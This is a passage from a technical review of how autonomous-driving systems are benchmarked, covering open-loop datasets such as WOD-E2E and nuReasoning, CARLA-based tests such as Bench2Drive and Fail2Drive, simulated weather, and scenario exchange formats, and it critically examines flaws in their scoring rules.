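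They also trained detectors on artificially degraded images. This improved robustness at first, but the gains shrank, and too much training made some results worse. Developers who train with a benchmark's own filters may partly be teaching the detector to recognise those filters.

### Whether artificial fog predicts performance in real fog

In *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds* (2021), Hahner and colleagues added simulated fog to lidar recordings made in clear weather, trained detectors on the result and tested them on real fog from *Seeing Through Fog*. These detectors did better than ones trained without the simulated fog. So the simulation captured something useful about real fog, at least when it followed the physics of the sensor.

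A benchmark needs more than that, because its scores should rank systems as tests in real fog would. The best-known evidence comes from ordinary photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 classifiers and found that robustness to artificial corruptions poorly predicted robustness on naturally different images. Fog is a simpler and more physical change than most of those they studied, so the result may not carry over to driving, but benchmark designers should have to show that it doesn't. RoboDriveBench and the first-failure study both use only artificial conditions, and neither includes a check against real weather.

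ACDC's image pairs would allow a fairly direct check of whether artificial fog ranks systems the same way real fog does. A tester could add fog to the clear image in each pair, score several systems on the artificial and the real fog, and compare the rankings. Four detectors would be too few, because they can be ranked in only 24 ways. Two unrelated tests would agree completely about 4% of the time, and partial agreement would be common. A comparison of 20 or 30 systems would be informative. It would also show whether the artificial fog is too easy overall, which matters for setting operating limits even when the ranking is right. Until someone does this check for a particular corruption, scores on it are most useful for finding weaknesses to confirm in real weather.

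### Recordings of rare situations

Besides bad weather, autonomous vehicles must handle events such as a falling scooter or a confused cyclist, which software can't easily add to an old recording. Companies with large fleets can search their logs for such events instead. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Waymo dataset of 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, with 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Waymo gives the total as about 12 hours, but the segments add up to 22.3 hours.

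A system must plan the next five seconds of driving from the images of eight cameras, the car's recent movements and a simple route command such as "go left". The segments fall into 11 categories, including construction, pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, debris and special vehicles. Intersections, debris and pedestrians are the largest categories.

Waymo says these situations occur in less than 0.03% of driving, based on a check of 6,391,012 miles of logs. Automatic rules and an AI model kept 6,888 of those miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers accepted about 30% of what was kept. The 0.03% is therefore the share of miles that passed every stage of filtering, roughly one in 3,100, for all categories together. Most individual situations are presumably much rarer.

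Rare events often have several reasonable responses. A driver might brake for an obstacle or steer around it, and a score based on distance from the recorded path would penalise whichever response the recorded driver didn't choose.

1. A human rater finds the critical moment in the segment, when the event is visible and the car has to make a decision.
2. Software proposes up to 64 paths and narrows them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The rater picks three, at least one of which must be good driving.
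3. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when problems coincide. The best path must have at least 6 points.
4. The scoring program compares the tested system's path with each of the three after 3 and 5 seconds. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, it allows 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways at 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. The allowances shrink at lower speeds, to half these values below 1.4 m/s.
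5. Inside the allowance, the system gets the rater's points. Outside it, the program divides the larger deviation by its allowance, subtracts 1 to get the excess e, and multiplies the points by 0.1ᵉ.
6. The program takes the best match among the three paths at each time and averages the two results. It raises any final score below 4 to 4.

Suppose the best path has 10 points and the other two are far away. The system is 3 metres behind the best path at 3 seconds, which is within the allowance, so it gets 10. At 5 seconds it is 10.8 metres behind, or 1.5 times the allowance. The excess is 0.5, so it gets 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. The average of the two scores is 6.6.

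The minimum of 4 makes the score easy to misread. In one of Waymo's examples, the system gets 4 for turning right when every rated path turns left. A path that raters gave 1 for causing a collision would also earn 4. The six systems that Xu and colleagues discuss in detail average between 7.54 and 7.99. An average of 7.99 could mean that a system drives fairly well everywhere, or that it drives perfectly in two-thirds of the segments and gets the minimum in the rest. A tester who cares about failures therefore needs the share of segments at the minimum as well as the average.

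The top system, Poutine, had also trained with the Rater Feedback Score as its reward. This may well have improved its driving, but it makes the score a less independent measure of Poutine than of the other systems.

The choice of critical moment may also give the tested system a hint about the right answer, apart from the images. Raters usually choose a frame in which the recorded car has just started to brake or change lanes, and the system receives the car's recent speed and acceleration. Xu and colleagues mention research on nuScenes in which extrapolating a car's past motion did well without any camera images. Running each system again with blank images would show how much of its score comes from the hint.

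### What two newer datasets add

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş et al., 2026) presents KITScenes LongTail, which contains 1,000 nine-second scenarios from south-western Germany, selected for conditions such as heavy rain, snow, night, roadworks, accidents and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. Its score also uses several reference paths, but these can include crashes, which score 0 out of 10, and leaving the road, which scores 1. A path that follows an expert's gets up to 10, one at the wrong speed up to 7, and a safe one that ignores the route instruction up to 4. Including crashes removes part of the problem with Waymo's minimum, but only for crashes that resemble a reference path, because a path that resembles none of them normally gets 3.5, less a deduction for jerky driving.

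The seven driving models in the main comparison averaged between 2.7 and 5.1. Wagner and colleagues tested ten models that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. Depending on the model, the path failed to match the written plan in 50 to 97% of scenarios. One model's written plan was to slow down and steer slightly left because part of its lane was closed, but its path continued straight ahead at the same speed. For all but the two best planners, a simple program that carried out the written plan scored better than the model's own path. A car can therefore pass a test that only requires its model to describe a hazard, and still drive into that hazard. The Waymo in San Antonio similarly recognised the water but did not stop.

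nuReasoning, from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the self-driving company Motional, is much larger. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, collected 20,000 clips of 20 seconds from cities including Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. Unlike WOD-E2E, it includes lidar data, maps and the positions of surrounding objects, so the scoring program can check a planned path for collisions. The planning score for each clip is

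score = collision × road × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity)

Each part runs from 0 to 1. Collision falls to 0 if the car would be at fault in hitting a road user and to 0.5 if it would hit a fixed object. Road falls to 0 if any corner of the car leaves the mapped road surface. Similarity falls from 1 when the planned endpoint is within a metre of the recorded one to 0 when it is more than 8 metres away.

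The results give an idea of how much distribution shift matters. Huang and colleagues trained one model on an older dataset of mostly ordinary driving, and it scored 52.6 out of 100 on nuReasoning. The same design scored 65.0 when trained on nuReasoning's own clips, and 73.1 when the training also included explanations of the scene, the decision and the alternatives. The team notes that sensor differences may account for some of the gap between the first two scores.

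The selection rule accepts a clip only if something unusual clearly changed how the recorded car drove, for instance by making it brake. This filters out irrelevant oddities, but it also excludes scenes where the car should have reacted and didn't. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars could drive past a stopped school bus without slowing. A clip of that failure would look like normal driving under this rule.

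### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

None of the three datasets offers a ready-made test for either of the situations that led to Waymo's 2026 recalls.

| Dataset | Flooded roads | Closed freeway lanes |
|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E | Among the search criteria for the debris category, without a count | Construction closures are among the criteria, but not freeway lanes specifically |
| KITScenes LongTail | Not a listed scenario type | Road closures and construction zones, but not motorway lanes specifically |
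| nuReasoning | Part of the category for road-surface hazards, without a count | Lane closures belong to work zones, which make up 42.8% of training clips, without a count for freeways |

To score a system on floods, a tester would have to find the flood clips by hand, and there might be very few. If the system handled ten out of ten clips correctly, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than 26% of such cases.

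Even then, the score might reward the wrong behaviour. For example, the recorded car might have stopped after 10 metres, just before a flood, while the tested system plans to drive 40 metres, smoothly through the water. Under nuReasoning's formula, both safety checks give 1, because water isn't one of the objects in the collision check and a flooded lane is still road on the map. The system gets full marks for progress and comfort and none for similarity, for a total of 50 out of 100.

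If the recorded car drove 40 metres through shallow water and a more cautious system stops gently after 20, the cautious system gets half marks for progress, full marks for comfort and none for similarity, a total of 35 out of 100. The system that drives into the flood scores higher. A closed lane is less of a problem because cones and barriers do count as fixed objects, although hitting one only halves the score. Anyone using the formula for floods should mark the water as an area that the car must not enter.

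### How errors build up unseen

All three datasets for rare situations test five-second plans that start from a position the recorded car reached safely. A system that drifts 0.5 metres to the right every five seconds would lose no marks under Waymo's score, which allows 1.8 metres of sideways error. Each new segment starts from the recorded position, so the drift never adds up. On a real road it would. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so it would cross the line within ten seconds unless the system corrected it.

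An open-loop test, which uses recorded data, can't show whether a driving system corrects its own mistakes. Human and robot drivers mostly stay near the middle of the lane, so a system trained on their recordings has few examples of how to return to it. Suppose a system makes ten decisions per second, each with a 0.1% chance of being bad. In an open-loop test of 1,000 decisions, it makes one bad decision on average and scores 99.9%. If the system could never recover from a bad decision on the road, 63% of 100-second drives would go wrong. Real systems recover from many mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but it can't be estimated from the open-loop score.

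Bad weather probably makes this worse. A camera that briefly loses the lane markings on a snowy road may cause a small steering error, and the new angle may make the markings harder to find. A system that slows down in fog, by contrast, gains time and a closer view of a pedestrian before it must decide, but a recording continues at the original speed, so the test does not capture this benefit.

Other road users don't react either. In nuReasoning, they follow their recorded paths, so a vehicle behind may hit a tested car that brakes suddenly. The scoring rules sensibly don't penalise the tested car for being hit from behind, but as a result, dangerous, needless braking can pass the collision check.

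Wagner and colleagues compared their score with closed-loop driving scores in a simulator and found a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Plain distance from the recorded path had a correlation of −0.45, which is negative because a larger distance is worse. Squaring these values suggests that the new score accounts for about 35% of the variation in closed-loop results and plain distance for about 20%. But all the paths in this comparison came from one driving model, so the results don't establish that the score would rank different models correctly.

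Waymo chose an open-loop test because realistic sensor simulation takes too much computing power, but Huang and colleagues state that judging recovery and accumulated errors requires closed-loop testing. The length of the plan also limits the test. When a Waymo stopped in front of the water on Oak Street in San Francisco, stopping was probably the right thing to do for the first five seconds.

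## Testing in a driving simulator

In a simulator, a test can continue past the first five seconds. If a car stops in front of a flood, the tester can see whether it then turns round, waits or keeps blocking the lane. Small steering errors can build up, and other cars can react to what the car does. Nobody gets hurt in a crash, so the tester can repeat the test as often as necessary. Most academic studies of closed-loop driving use CARLA.

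### One run in CARLA

CARLA has a server, which computes the streets, traffic and physics, and one or more clients. According to CARLA's *Core concepts*, a client is the program a tester runs to request information or change the simulation.

A test might be a 200-metre route on which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The driving system receives the route as a list of points, each with a command such as "turn left at the intersection" or "continue in the current lane". The points can be hundreds of metres apart, so the system can't simply steer from one to the next. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the rules of its public competition, allow up to eight cameras, two lidars and four radars, plus satellite positioning, a motion sensor and a speedometer. The rules bar systems from reading the simulator's own record of where everything is.

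The server advances the world in small steps, usually a twentieth of a second each. At every step it calculates what the sensors would pick up, the system responds with steering, throttle and brake commands, and the server moves the car. When the car reaches a trigger point near the van, the pedestrian starts walking. If the car brakes early, the next image shows the pedestrian further away than if it brakes late.

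The scoring software records infractions such as collisions and red-light violations. It ends the run if the car strays more than 30 metres from the route or does nothing for 180 simulated seconds. The simulator normally waits for the driving system's response before taking the next step. A system that needs a full second to compute each response is therefore not penalised for the delay, even though a pedestrian on a real road would keep walking during that second.

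### Calculating the driving score

The driving score for a route is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by an infraction penalty between 0 and 1. In version 2.0 of the rules, the penalty is the product of one factor for every infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* changed this to

penalty = 1 / (1 + sum of infraction points)

| Infraction | Factor in version 2.0 | Points in version 2.1 |
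|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

A car that completes 80% of its route, hits another vehicle and runs a red light scores 80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 33.6 under version 2.0 of the rules and 80 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 38.1 under version 2.1. A published score therefore needs the version of the rules next to it.

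CARLA replaced its old scoring formula because teams could raise their scores by making the car stop early. For example, a car that hits ten vehicles, evenly spaced along a route, would score 0.6 under version 2.0 if it finished, but 7.2 if it stopped for good after a fifth of the route and two collisions. Under version 2.1, it would score 12.5 for finishing and 8.3 for stopping.

The new formula doesn't remove this incentive when the danger is concentrated in one place, as it usually is in a stress test. A car that drives 60% of a route cleanly and then stops for good scores 60. If it continues, hits a pedestrian and finishes the route, it scores 50. Testers should therefore also report the success rate, because a car that stops partway doesn't count as a success.

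The rules also penalise cars that drive much more slowly than nearby traffic. This makes sense in clear weather, but in fog a car could lose points for slowing down sensibly if the simulated traffic keeps its usual speed.

### Bench2Drive and the problem of familiar scenarios

On the leaderboard's long routes, the multiplied penalties pushed scores below 10 out of 100, which made systems hard to tell apart. Bench2Drive, published in 2024, instead has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one safety-critical situation. It covers 23 weather settings and 44 types of interactive scenario, such as merging, overtaking and giving way. It supplies a common training dataset, so teams can compare methods trained on the same data. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that its comfort score favours cars that stand still, which makes that score less useful than its driving score and success rate.

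Bench2Drive can't measure the effect of weather on driving, although it includes 23 weather settings. Its 220 routes can cover at most 22% of the 1,012 possible combinations of those settings with its 44 scenario types. If a car fails to merge in fog, there is no matched route in clear weather to show whether the fog caused the failure. Each scenario type has only about five routes, so a single route can change its success rate by 20 percentage points.

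A bigger weakness is that the systems have usually trained on conditions similar to those in the test. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) classes Bench2Drive as a "training" benchmark because the systems have already seen the test towns during training. They have also seen the same types of scenario, with the same models of cars, cones and pedestrians. A system could learn to change lanes at a certain warning sign without learning to avoid whatever is blocking the road.

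Scores on these familiar cases are now close to the maximum. *ROSE-Drive* (2026), which adds a layer of software around existing driving models, reached driving scores of about 97.7 on two versions of Bench2Drive. Scores this high leave little room to distinguish the best systems, and they are very weak evidence of how those systems would handle something new.

### Disturbing the sensors and delaying the response

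Testers can make familiar routes harder by disturbing the system's inputs or response time. Bench2Drive-Robust (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this to released models in closed-loop tests. It uses the kinds of disturbances that a system meets once it runs in a vehicle, which *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls "deployment perturbations".

Slow computing is one such problem. *SWIFT* (2026) measured its effect on Bench2Drive by letting the simulated world continue while the driving system was still working on its response. The car kept its previous steering, throttle and brake commands until the new ones arrived.

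| Delay | Distance covered at 50 km/h | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1.4 m | 75.6 |
| 0.5 seconds | 6.9 m | 50.2 |
| 1 second | 13.9 m | 11.3 |

The success rate fell from 52.1% with the shortest delay to 0.9% with the longest, or about six successful runs out of 660. *SWIFT* presents this as confirmation that closed-loop driving requires a delay of no more than about 0.1 seconds. The evidence for that exact limit is weaker, because the test included no delays between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds and the acceptable delay probably depends on speed. But the results do show that a standard CARLA score can greatly overstate how well a slow system would drive, because the simulation pauses while the system computes.

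Closed-loop studies of disturbed camera images are often small. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested five models on ten Bench2Drive routes, with random image noise at the strongest of five levels, to see whether a model could drive better by adjusting itself during the run. The driving score improved for all five. But with ten routes, a single route changes the success rate by ten percentage points. When there were several configurations, the authors reported the one with the highest score after adjustment, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new routes.

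A model's rank on clean images is a poor guide to its rank on disturbed ones. Fu and colleagues compared 11 models on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans on recorded data. When they added artificial snow to the images, 17 of the 55 pairs of models swapped order. This was an open-loop test, but there is no obvious reason to expect rankings to be more stable in closed-loop tests, where errors can build up.

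They also found that training on disturbances improves scores under them, much as training on scenarios does. Training a model on blurred and darkened images cut the average drop in its score under those two disturbances from 2.20 points to 0.38, on a scale of 0 to 100. Its gain under disturbances it hadn't trained on came almost entirely from motion blur, which resembles the blur used in training. Publishing a fixed set of disturbances makes results comparable but also lets developers train for them.

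### Matched pairs in Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests routes in pairs to separate unfamiliarity from ordinary difficulty. The benchmark, released in April, has 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road layout and traffic. One contains a standard CARLA situation, or sometimes no special situation, and the other introduces a single change, such as a deer in place of a pedestrian. The routes average 219 metres and are spread across a large simulated area of towns and countryside.

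The changes fall into 17 new scenario classes in four categories. This table gives the average drops for the four models that did best on the familiar routes.

| What the car has to do | New scenario classes | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Behave in an unfamiliar way | Fully blocked road; wall across the road; pedestrians walking in the lane; pedestrian crossing at a construction site | 53.6% |
| Steer around something unfamiliar | Oddly parked vehicles; altered construction sites; unfamiliar obstacles | 33.6% |
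| Brake for something unfamiliar | Animals; obscured stop signs; braking car without brake lights; ordinary vehicle taking the right of way; pedestrian emerging from behind a new object | 7.2% |
| Ignore something harmless | Construction to the right of the road; construction in the opposite lane; printed images of a child or a red light; objects that don't block the lane; crowds on the pavement | 4.4% |

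These drops are in the harmonic mean of the driving score D and the success rate S, 2DS / (D + S). This mean is 0 if the success rate is 0, even if the car covers most of the route.

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models, running each with three random seeds. Six use sensor data, while PlanT 2.0 gets the exact positions of objects from the simulator. The average success rate fell from 63% on familiar routes to 48% on changed ones, a loss of 15 percentage points. The mean of the seven models' relative drops was 22.8%.

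The success rates in this test must include some runs with less than a perfect driving score, although *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* defines success on Bench2Drive as a perfect score. One model, TCP, had a success rate of 39.1% on familiar routes and an average driving score of 24.7. If every successful run had scored 100, the average would have been at least 39.1. Slow driving probably lowers the score without making the run a failure. Anyone repeating the test should check this rule before comparing success rates.

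The team also built a rule-based driver, PDMLite-F2D, to check whether each scenario is solvable. It knows the positions of all objects and has rules for the new situations. It succeeded in 97.0% of familiar runs and 95.3% of changed ones, so impossible scenarios can't explain most of the learned models' failures. This check helps guard against what Li and colleagues call false rejection.

A scenario that the rule-based driver solves may still be impossible for a system that relies on sensors, because the rule-based driver can react to a pedestrian whom a camera can't yet see behind a parked van. A stricter check would give the rule-based driver information only about objects in the clear line of sight of the car's sensors.

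### How the models failed

In the fully blocked scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales cover the whole road. The car must stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the obstacle. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5%, although it was given the objects' positions. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, had the smallest drop of the four models, 26.7%. In one run it correctly detected a vehicle across the road, which a component-level test of object detection would have counted as a success, but it planned to continue at full speed and crashed.

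A wall across the road was even harder. In four of the five cases the wall showed a large photograph of a road, and in the fifth it was plain brick. All four models' combined scores fell from about 100 to 0. In one run, SimLingo, which uses a single front camera, adjusted its plan to follow the road in the photograph and identified a vehicle in the picture. But a score of 0 means that every model also failed at the brick wall, so the photographs can't fully explain the failures. TransFuser++ failed too, although its lidar measures the distance to a wall regardless of the picture on it.

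The matching is imperfect for these two scenarios because the familiar partner is the same road without any obstacle. The drop therefore combines the difficulty of stopping for an obstacle with the effect of an unfamiliar situation. A better partner would be a road blocked by something the models had learned to stop for, but there may be no such partner because, as Gerstenecker and colleagues point out, the models' training included only obstacles they could drive around.

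The unfamiliar obstacles provide cleaner evidence, because the matching routes contain a standard parked vehicle or construction site. The new obstacles were large and clearly visible to cameras and lidar, and many came from the same source as CARLA's standard objects. Combined scores were still only 11 to 12 for three of the models and 23 for TransFuser++. The models seem to have learned to avoid particular objects rather than occupied space in general.

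Changes to construction sites support this explanation. When the team removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s combined score fell from 33 to 0, while SimLingo's fell from 76 to 56. TransFuser++ was already doing badly with the sign in place, so its drop to 0 is weaker evidence than it appears. PlanT 2.0 provides clearer evidence, scoring 100 at the standard site and 0 when the team removed the traffic cones but left the warning sign. It had the sign's position, so poor vision can't have been the cause.

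People walking in the lane caused similar problems. SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and the model hit someone in 87% of runs. The text it produced alongside its driving commands often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

The braking tests went better. The models often treated a deer or zebra as a pedestrian and responded correctly, but missed pigs and crocodiles more often. Stickers and snow on stop signs did not affect three of the four models. The fourth, SimLingo, still recognised the signs, but its stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios because it stopped too far before the line, which CARLA counts as an infraction. On a real road, stopping early would usually be much less dangerous than driving through, so testers should examine the failed runs as well as the failure rate.

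Fail2Drive tests rare traffic situations and unfamiliar objects. None of its 17 classes changes the weather or damages a sensor, and the snow on its stop signs is only a texture. Its pairing method would work just as well for fog, with a clear and a foggy version of every route.

Later systems score much higher on Fail2Drive. *ROSE-Drive* raised the success rate of one model from 64% to 89%, averaged over the familiar and changed routes, and reached a driving score of 90.3 with another. Its developers added a stage that extends the system to Fail2Drive's conditions. On routes held out from development, the driving score still rose from 79.5 to 91.8, so the system hadn't just memorised individual routes. Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its routes, scenario definitions or objects. Whether or not this stage complied, the results mainly measure how well developers can prepare a system for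 known rare cases, and are weak evidence of how it would handle a blocked road that nobody has prepared it for.

### Generating critical scenarios

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, and designers may miss important cases. SafeBench, which Xu, Ding and colleagues released in 2022, was an early attempt to standardise automatic scenario generation. It runs in CARLA and uses several algorithms to search for dangerous versions of a few basic situations, for example by changing when and how another road user crosses the car's path.

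Tu et al. (2026) extend this approach to weather in *Risk-aware diffusion model for generating extreme weather scenarios and safety evaluation*. They trained a generator on 13 types of measurement from Chinese weather stations, including air pressure, wind speed, humidity and rainfall. The generator produces weather settings, SafeBench runs a driving system in them, and the riskiest settings guide the next round. They report that this raised collision rates.

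Searching for scenarios that make a driving system fail is a good way to find weaknesses, but if the search adapts to each system, every system gets a different test and their failure rates can't be compared. The search also favours failures on purpose, so its failure rate isn't an estimate of the risk on real roads. To turn the results into a benchmark, testers have to fix a set of scenarios and run all systems on it, preferably including systems that weren't used in the search.

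In *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use language models to create unusual behaviour. Their benchmark, SemanticPlan, adds people and vehicles to real traffic scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of driving logs. It has more than 230 scenarios of over 50 types, with one to eight added road users in each. Every two seconds, a language model receives a role, a description of the scene and the result of its last action. For a pedestrian, it chooses a direction and speed, and can also choose an action such as picking up a box or getting into a car. A separate model turns the chosen movement into a realistic path.

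In the part of the benchmark about collisions, the best of eight planners, PDM Hybrid, scored 0.774 out of 1 for safety and 0.651 overall. Diffusion Planner made the most progress along its routes, at 0.935, but scored only 0.425 for safety. The other part covers situations where the car must understand what people want, such as a police officer's instruction or a blocked road where honking might help. There, a simple rule-based planner scored 0.353, and adding a language model raised this to 0.389. Letting the language model also tell the car to stop cut the penalty in the general scenarios from 0.561 to 0.146, but the car made so much less progress that its overall score fell to 0.309.

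The collision tests are less interactive than the general description suggests. To save computing time, Gu and colleagues generated the pedestrians' paths beforehand and replayed the same paths for every planner, so a pedestrian can't step back when the car fails to brake. Pedestrians do respond in the part about understanding people, which took 15.1 hours to run with a simple planner, versus 1.5 hours for the collision tests.

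The language models also don't always produce the behaviour the scenario requires. In ten types of scenario that software could check automatically, the added road users completed the intended behaviour 88.9% of the time. If a delivery worker is supposed to walk into the road but doesn't, the car passes without facing the intended test. Testers should exclude such runs or report them separately before looking at how the car drove.

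### Simulators rebuilt from real recordings

CARLA's streets look artificial, so a camera-based system trained on real images may fail there only because the pictures look different. Some newer simulators rebuild a real scene from recordings and calculate what a camera would see from a slightly different position. NeuroNCAP (2024) does this with a neural network that learns the colour and density at each point in the scene. HUGSIM (2024) represents the scene as many small, coloured, partly transparent blobs, which a computer can draw quickly. Both can add vehicles on a collision course and let the tested car respond.

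These images look much more like those from a real camera, at least near the recorded path. They get worse further away because the original cameras did not record the scene from there. This is a problem for stress tests, where the car may have to swerve sharply off that path. The weather also comes from the recording. A tester who adds fog to a sunny scene has to model the fog's effect on every sensor, just as with artificial corruption of recorded data.

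Gerstenecker and colleagues call this kind of simulator promising, but argue that existing work lacks a wide variety of unfamiliar scenarios and a way to attribute failures to their causes. Matched pairs could help with the second problem, since a tester can run the same rebuilt scene with and without an added obstacle. Running the rebuilt scene unchanged would also show how much the rebuilding itself reduces performance.

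### What simulated weather leaves out

In the CARLA simulator, bad weather mainly changes the camera images. According to the CARLA documentation page *1st. World and client*, weather changes "do not affect physics" and are visible only to cameras. The documentation of Scenic, a language for writing scenarios, reproduces CARLA's descriptions of the individual weather settings. Cloud, rain and puddles affect only the colour camera, and wind moves clouds, raindrops and plants but doesn't push the car.

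A simulated lidar in CARLA works as well in dense fog as in clear air, but a real lidar can lose almost all of its signal in fog. A CARLA test in fog could therefore make a system with lidar look much safer than it is.

Braking is equally unrealistic. If rain reduces the friction coefficient from 0.8 to 0.4, the braking distance from 50 km/h doubles from about 12 to 25 metres. In CARLA it stays at 12 metres, because the rain setting changes how the road looks but not its grip. Testers can add "friction triggers", areas in which they set the grip of the wheels themselves. Anyone who uses CARLA to test driving in rain should add these and report the values.

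Puddles in the simulator have no depth that could affect the car, so no puddle setting can reproduce the San Antonio incident. A car can drive through what looks like a flooded road without slowing down or floating, and the driving score won't penalise it. As with nuReasoning, testers have to mark the water as a forbidden area themselves.

CARLA's weather settings, listed in docs.rs' *carla 0.14.1*, include rain, fog, wind and wetness, but not snow, ice or spray from other vehicles. CARLA's current source file *Weather.h* (2026) adds visual effects for rain on the lens and for dust storms. Bench2Drive and Fail2Drive use the older version 0.9.15, and moving them to a newer one could change the images and therefore the scores.

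Other simulators have different gaps. Rain in monoDrive also weakens the lidar signal, but the simulator has no other precipitation. SemanticPlan gives planners a list of nearby objects instead of camera images, so it can't test how well a system sees in bad weather. SafeBench inherits CARLA's limits. Tu et al. write that heavy rain in CARLA and SafeBench reduces tyre grip and lengthens braking distances, but CARLA's documentation contradicts this. Unless they changed the friction separately, any extra collisions in their rainy scenarios must have a cause other than reduced grip.

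Researchers who want to test dirty lenses or faulty sensors in a simulator usually have to add these faults themselves. For *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote software to simulate eight camera faults, including mud on the lens and sun flare, and five lidar faults, including a blocked section of the view. They tested their system in CARLA, where it handled the faults better than the systems they compared it with. They had also trained it on faults from the same software, although they kept the test routes and exact severities out of the training. Another laboratory might simulate mud with a different shape, size and transparency, and there is no standard for deciding which version is right.

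### From the simulator to the road

Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that good results in CARLA don't prove that a system will work on real roads, but they argue that robustness in CARLA is "a necessary prerequisite". The matched design is the best reason to take their results seriously. Both routes in a pair have the same artificial graphics and simplified physics, so the graphics and physics can't easily explain why a model succeeds on one route and fails on the other.

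But "necessary" is too strong for driving systems in general. A system trained on real camera images might fail in CARLA because the graphics look different, and still stop reliably for a real wall. The argument is stronger for the models in the study, most of which were trained in CARLA. If they can't handle a new obstacle in that simulator, we have little reason to expect their training method to produce a system that handles new obstacles on real roads, which vary far more.

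When a vehicle built for real roads fails in a simulator, the failure is best treated as a case to investigate. The tester can first run the familiar version of the scenario. If the system fails there too, the simulator may be the problem. If it fails only in the changed version, the next step is to repeat the case on a track, with a soft obstacle and measured grip.

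## Using scenario libraries and exchange formats

Testers need scenarios in a shared format to repeat a failed case in a second simulator or to start from cases that others have used. Scenario libraries store these cases, and exchange formats let testers move them between tools.

### From a search to a running test

A library entry for a pedestrian crossing at night in rain typically contains a description of the events, a road map, a set of parameters with values or ranges, and searchable tags such as "pedestrian", "night" and "rain". ASAM, the industry association that maintains the main exchange formats, describes what a tester does after the search in *Workflows for test engineers*. The engineer builds an abstract version of the desired behaviour, connects to the database, generates a file in the OpenSCENARIO format and imports it into the simulator. The document has only a "TODO" placeholder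 where it should explain how to connect to the database. According to ASAM, the resulting scenario will have "the same functionality" as on the original platform.

According to *Txt2Sce* (2025), an OpenSCENARIO file declares parameters, points to catalogues of reusable vehicles and actions, describes the road users, and includes a storyboard that sets out what happens and what triggers each action. In the example, the storyboard might start the pedestrian walking when the car is 30 metres away. The road network is not part of the format, so the file refers to a separate map, usually in ASAM's OpenDRIVE format.

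The tester still has to choose among the search results, set the rain rate and the car's speed, connect the driving system, write a pass rule and decide how many times to repeat the run. The standards help with some of these choices.

| Standard | What it fixes | What the tester still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDRIVE | The geometry of roads, lanes and junctions | How the road and its surroundings look to a camera |
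| OpenSCENARIO XML | The road users, their actions and the triggers | The simulator, the driving system and the pass rule |
| OpenSCENARIO DSL | Much the same, in a language that can also describe whole families of scenarios | Which members of the family to run |
| OpenLABEL | A format for labelling recordings and tagging scenarios | Which scenarios to select by tag |
| OpenODD | A way to write an ODD that software can read | The limits themselves |
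| ISO 34502 | A process for deriving critical scenarios from disturbances to perception, traffic and vehicle control | Parameter ranges, and how safe is safe enough |
| ISO 34504 | Categories and tags for scenarios | How many scenarios to take from each category |
| ISO 34505 | A procedure for evaluating scenarios and turning them into test cases | The actual cases and their pass limits |

OpenSCENARIO XML describes weather better than CARLA's 0-to-100 scales do. It gives fog as a visual range in metres, precipitation in millimetres per hour and road friction as a multiplier. But like PAS 1883, it has no field for drop sizes and gives no depth for water on the road, using labels such as "low flooded" and "high flooded" instead.

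A simulator may also ignore part of a file. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) describes trying its scenarios in CARLA and in esmini, a lightweight OpenSCENARIO player, and warns that tools did not support every attribute of the standard. *OSC2Runner* (Gamage and Gamage, 2026) reports that most scenario-based testing still relies on the XML version of OpenSCENARIO because simulators can't run the newer DSL version directly, and it presents a translator to run the DSL in CARLA.

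Converting a scenario from one format to another can change the test. *Automatic Traffic Scenario Conversion from OpenSCENARIO to CommonRoad* (2023) describes a converter that plays the scenario in the esmini simulator and records how each road user moves. If the original pedestrian starts walking when the car is 30 metres away, the recorded pedestrian starts at a fixed time instead. A car that approaches more slowly than the one in esmini could arrive after the pedestrian has crossed, and pass the test without facing the hazard.

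### What the main libraries contain

The libraries differ in where their scenarios come from and who can use them.

| Library | Origin of the scenarios | Access | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Pool | Contributions from its users | Credits, which users earn by contributing | No public ranking of systems |
| StreetWise | Real driving data, analysed by the Dutch research organisation TNO | Mainly TNO's partners and customers | No public ranking |
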